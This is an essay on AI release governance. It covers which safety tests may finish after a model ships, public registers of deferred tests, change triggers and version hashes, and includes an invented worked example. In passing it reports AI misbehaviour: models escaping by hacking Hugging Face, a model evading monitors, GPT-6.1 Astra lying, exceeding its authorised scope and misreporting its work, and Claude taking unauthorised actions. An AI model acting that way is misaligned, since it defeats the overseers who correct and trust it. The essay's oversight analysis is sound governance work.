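A public register of unfinished evaluations only helps if the tests on it can safely wait. If a developer releases a model in March and accurately lists its biological weapons test as "due in April", people will still have used the model for weeks before anyone knows whether it is dangerous. Someone therefore has to decide which tests may finish after release.

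### What may wait

A test may wait only if no reasonably likely result would have stopped the release. To apply this rule:

1. List every unfinished test, with the worst result that is reasonably likely.
2. Write down what you would do if that result arrived today. If you would cancel or postpone the release, finish the test first.
3. If the test would take months, look for safeguards that would make the release acceptable even with the worst result, and test those safeguards before release.
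4. For questions that only wide use can answer, decide how many people get the model at first and what would make you stop.
5. Write a public record for each test that is left.

A customer can't stop a release, but it can ask the second question about its own use. A hospital might wait for a result that a games company could ignore. A regulator can ask for the developer's list and look for tests that are in the wrong group. If any developer has run the same kind of test before a release, it is hard to argue that only wide use can answer the question.

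| Question | When to answer it |
|---|---|
| Can the model help a beginner make a biological weapon? | Before release, or release with tested filters as if the answer were yes |
| Can experts get past the filters? | Before |
| Does the model exceed its permissions in simulated office work? | Before |
| How often does it do so in customers' real offices? | After |
| How do thousands of agents behave when they interact? | Small groups before, large ones after |
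| How does a year of daily conversation affect people? | After |
| How often do the filters block harmless requests? | A rough figure before, a precise one after |

The fifth question matters more as companies run agents in large groups. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, says that testing agents one at a time does not always predict how they behave together, and that group size can change the outcome.

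Anthropic took the third step with Claude Opus 4. It treated the model as though it had crossed the weapons threshold, so even the worst result of a trial with beginners would only have confirmed that the filters were necessary. Anthropic could therefore reasonably leave the trial until after release, but it still needed to test the filters beforehand.

The main reason to finish the other tests before release is that a developer who gets a bad result afterwards cannot prevent harm that has already occurred, even by withdrawing the model at once. Withdrawing a model is also a harder decision than postponing it, because a safety team only has to raise a serious doubt before launch, but afterwards has to justify taking a product away from paying customers.

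Suppose a test takes ten days and has a 2% chance of showing that a model is too dangerous to release. Over fifty releases, a developer that always waits for the result will lose 500 days and avoid, on average, one dangerous release. If it never waits, the public will have that dangerous model for ten days or more. The delays may not be worth it if the danger is that the model flatters people, but they almost certainly are if the model could help someone make a biological weapon, because one successful attack could kill thousands of people. The real delay is usually shorter, since the developer can run many tests during other launch work.

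### Holding the model back

OpenAI and Anthropic both held models back in 2026, so there is now some evidence of what waiting costs.

On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the company's Critical level for hacking. OpenAI isolated its test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and paused internal work that did not meet the new security rules. It also planned tests with government agencies and selected safety organisations.

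OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and left the detailed safety results to the system card at launch. The model and the card came out two days later, 27 days after the first announcement.

OpenAI has not disclosed the launch date it originally planned, so outsiders cannot tell how much of this time was delay. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives some of the costs:

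- A "significant number" of Astra workloads were still on hold on 18 August.
- OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which it restarted on 28 August.
- Monitoring used computing power equal to roughly 20% of the work it monitored.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. The pause followed the July escape, in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, so the pause did not result from Astra's rating alone.

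Even so, the UK AI Security Institute did not have time to finish testing whether Astra could evade monitoring. OpenAI was relying on monitoring as a second layer of protection, and its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when told to. A bad result could have been a reason to postpone the release, so this test should have come first.

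On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). People had expected the model to be much better at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and the other of whether it accurately reported what it had done.

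Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, its most aligned model to date. If OpenAI had relied on GPT-6 Astra's results and tested GPT-6.1 after launch, it would have put a worse-behaved model into ChatGPT. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, so users waited two to seven weeks longer than planned for an upgrade. How much OpenAI spent on the abandoned model is not public.

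Anthropic had paused some of its training in the summer after Claude took unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported on 1 September that most of it had resumed. In November Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, announced further delays in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). These are easy to confuse:

- Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes this as an experiment and a first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself.
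- It postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, mainly to protect the weights from theft and improve alignment.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) treated the six weeks as a delay to a release. Starting a model's training six weeks late does not determine its release date, so it helps to check whether an announcement concerns training, internal use or release.

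Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. In Lifland's model, the 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept to it throughout the coming period of rapid progress, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These are middle estimates from very wide ranges.

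Outsiders cannot yet verify any of the Anthropic delays. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on post-training anyway. Another commenter thought a whistleblower would expose a fake pause. To let outsiders check the 14-day wait, Anthropic could publish the date each model finished training and the date it first used the model for capabilities research.

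### What a checkable deferral contains

For a test that may wait, the developer needs a public record much like the FDA's entry for a drug study. It should contain:

- **The exact shipped version.** This means an identifier fixed to one snapshot, plus the versions of the system prompt and filters.
- **The test and its pass mark.** The developer sets both before release. "We will study agent safety" names neither.
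- **The reason for the delay.** "We ran out of time" may be honest, but it usually means that the release should wait.
- **Interim safeguards.** The entry should list the groups of users they cover, because Anthropic's biological filters were off for its contractors for eleven months.
- **Dated milestones.** There should be one for the plan, one for the end of data collection and one for the report.
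- **A person responsible.** A deputy helps if that person leaves.
- **A public status.** Someone outside the company should decide when the work is complete.
- **The action on a bad result.** It has to be specific enough for outsiders to see whether the developer took it.

Here is a complete record for Harrier 3, a model from a company called Northfold, both invented. The model is an agent with access to customers' files and email. Northfold tested it before release in 3,000 different simulated scenarios and it never exceeded its permissions, so its failure rate in such scenarios is probably below 0.1%. Northfold does not know how often the model will exceed its permissions in real offices.

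| Entry | Harrier 3 |
|---|---|
| Shipped version | harrier-3-2027-03-02, system prompt 14, filter set 6, released 2 March 2027 |
| Version tested before release | The same one, 8 to 19 February |
| Question | How often does the model use a file, account or tool that the customer has not authorised? |
| Test | An automated monitor reads 60,000 random agent sessions, at most one per customer account, and two people review each session it flags |
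| Check on the monitor | It must first catch at least 190 of 200 planted breaches |
| Pass mark | Five or fewer confirmed breaches |
| Reason for delay | Simulations cannot reproduce customers' own files, tools and permissions |
| Interim safeguards | Customers approve every payment, deletion and outgoing message; live monitoring covers the website, the API, staff and contractors |
| Milestones | Plan published 23 February; data collection ends 30 March; report published 13 April |
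| Person responsible | Dana Whitlock, head of deployment safety; deputy, Ravi Menon |
| Status on 2 March | Ongoing; only the outside auditor can mark it fulfilled |
| Action on a sixth confirmed breach | Northfold turns off unattended work within 24 hours and publishes the count within 7 days; if a fixed version has not passed a retest within 30 days, customers go back to Harrier 2 |

Northfold set the pass mark at five confirmed breaches because it wants to show that breaches happen in fewer than 1 in 5,000 sessions, or 12 in 60,000. If it finds five, the true rate could, by chance, be as high as about 10.5 per 60,000. If the monitor also misses one breach in ten, that figure rises to about 11.7, still below 12. With six confirmed breaches it would be about 13, so the model would fail. The limit of one session per account keeps the sessions reasonably independent. Northfold acts as soon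 as it confirms the sixth breach, without waiting for the report.

### When the model changes during the test

Suppose customers complain that Harrier 3 blocks too much ordinary work, and on 16 March Northfold loosens the filters and rewrites the system prompt. Half of its sessions would then come from one version and half from another. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers that would decide what a developer has to do after such a change:

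| Trigger | What sets it off | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A benchmark score moves past a set limit, refusals change significantly on a fixed set of safety prompts, or a new dangerous ability appears | Run the full evaluation again |
| Drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move past a set limit, although the model's identifier is the same | Update the documentation |
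| Component | The developer changes the system prompt, filters, retrieval system, routing, tools, computing budget per answer or tokenizer (the software that splits text into units for the model) | Record the change publicly within a fixed period |

The component trigger is the easiest to enforce, because the developer knows when it has edited a prompt and no one has to measure anything. It covers many changes that current rules miss, since those rules mostly concern the weights. But it could produce a very long log if a company constantly adjusts its routing, as OpenAI does.

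The drift trigger works without the developer's cooperation, because an outsider can send the same prompts every week and compare the answers. It detects broad changes best. If a model's rate of serious misbehaviour rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the average answer would hardly change and the trigger would probably not go off, but a harmless change of style might set it off.

For Harrier 3, the edit on 16 March sets off the component trigger. Northfold records the edit, repeats the safety prompts and the 3,000 scenarios, and finds no change large enough to require a full evaluation. But the original question was about real sessions, so Northfold restarts the count of 60,000 sessions. Data collection now ends on 13 April, and the report is due on 27 April. The public status changes to "delayed", and the original date of 13 April stays visible.

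Abraham and Bucknall have several doubts about their own proposal. They offer numerical limits only as illustrations, and they leave open which behaviours matter most and how much drift is acceptable. Developers could train models to do well on the fixed prompts while their behaviour on other prompts got worse. Changing the prompts regularly, or letting qualified outsiders keep some secret, would reduce this problem without eliminating it. The triggers also suit hosted models better than open-weight ones, because anyone can modify a model once its weights are public. Abraham and Bucknall also expect companies to resist rules that add costs and audits and limit their freedom to make changes.

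Outsiders also need permission to test the models. Many companies' terms could be read to forbid benchmarking, so *Silent Updates* recommends legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the company within a fixed period.

No one can apply a trigger without knowing that something changed. Replicate's hashes offer one way to tell, because they change whenever a deployment's contents do. Replicate also keeps old versions available, so a tester could rerun an evaluation on the same deployment months later. If Northfold printed a hash like this in its system card and returned it with every API answer, readers could tie the safety report to one exact model.

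A hash shows whether two versions are identical but not whether a difference matters, so it cannot replace retesting. Outsiders cannot calculate the hash of a closed model and would have to trust the company. An auditor with access to the company's servers could calculate it, and a false hash would be much harder to explain away than a vague sentence in a card. The hash should cover the system prompt and filters as well as the weights, because a hash of the weights alone would not have changed after Northfold's edit on 16 March.

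### Cost, rivals, attackers and gaming

The record takes a page, and a large company can manage the work behind it. If Northfold's monitor flags 1% of sessions and two reviewers each spend ten minutes on each of the 600 flags, the review takes 200 hours in total. Delaying a release or adding interim safeguards is a greater burden, and part of it falls on customers. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos from the general public in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, then released Fable 5 behind strict filters in June. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" sent a user to a weaker model. Small developers would find all this harder, so a register could start with the large companies to which SB 53's stricter duties already apply.

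A stronger objection is that a company waiting alone may lose customers to a less careful one. Anthropic gave a similar reason for weakening its policy. But the rule applies only to tests that could stop a release, and most of those take days or weeks. OpenAI held Astra back for 27 days and abandoned GPT-6.1, and it still competes with its rivals. Waits of several months would probably need a law that binds every company. Amodei suggests a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help improve its successors. Lifland thinks even that is too short, and that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown and an agreement with China.

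Some security experts think holding back a model achieves little. Nick Mo, the head of Ridge Security, says open-weight models can already do much the same and that limiting access for legitimate customers makes their job harder (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*). If he is right about a particular model, a bad test result might not be a reason to stop its release, but the developer should show this by running the same hacking tests on the best open-weight models. His claim is doubtful for Astra because it was much better than OpenAI's previous best model at finding and exploiting flaws.

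Attackers might use a public list of unfinished tests to decide where to look. This is less of a problem if the developer follows the rule, because tests of the most dangerous abilities will not be on the list. The record also doesn't have to include working attacks. For example, OpenAI disclosed that Astra had found two unknown flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, but did not describe them while it reported them to V8's maintainers. If the test prompts have to stay secret, the developer can publish a hash of the file containing them before release and give the file to an auditor, who can later confirm that nobody changed it.

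Developers may also learn to pass the test without fixing the problem, a point Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, made about GPT-6.1 Astra. Training a model to do better on the tests it failed does not necessarily remove the cause, so a developer needs evidence that the improvement extends to other situations. Fresh tests help provide that evidence. When Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark for exploiting software flaws, OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the benchmark from 20 flaws disclosed more recently.

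A lenient pass mark is harder to prevent, since the developer knows its model best. Setting the mark before release at least stops the company from moving it after a bad result. It also lets customers and auditors object before they depend on the model. For example, they could point out that allowing 1 breach in 5,000 sessions would mean 200 breaches a day for a company running a million sessions a day.

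The easiest way for a company to avoid breaking promises about testing is to make none. A register should therefore require an entry for every release, even if it reads "no tests outstanding", and give an outsider the authority to challenge it. John Strand, who owns the security firm Black Hills Information Security, told Muncaster that AI companies cannot be trusted to police themselves, and a register that Northfold both wrote and assessed would not address his objection.
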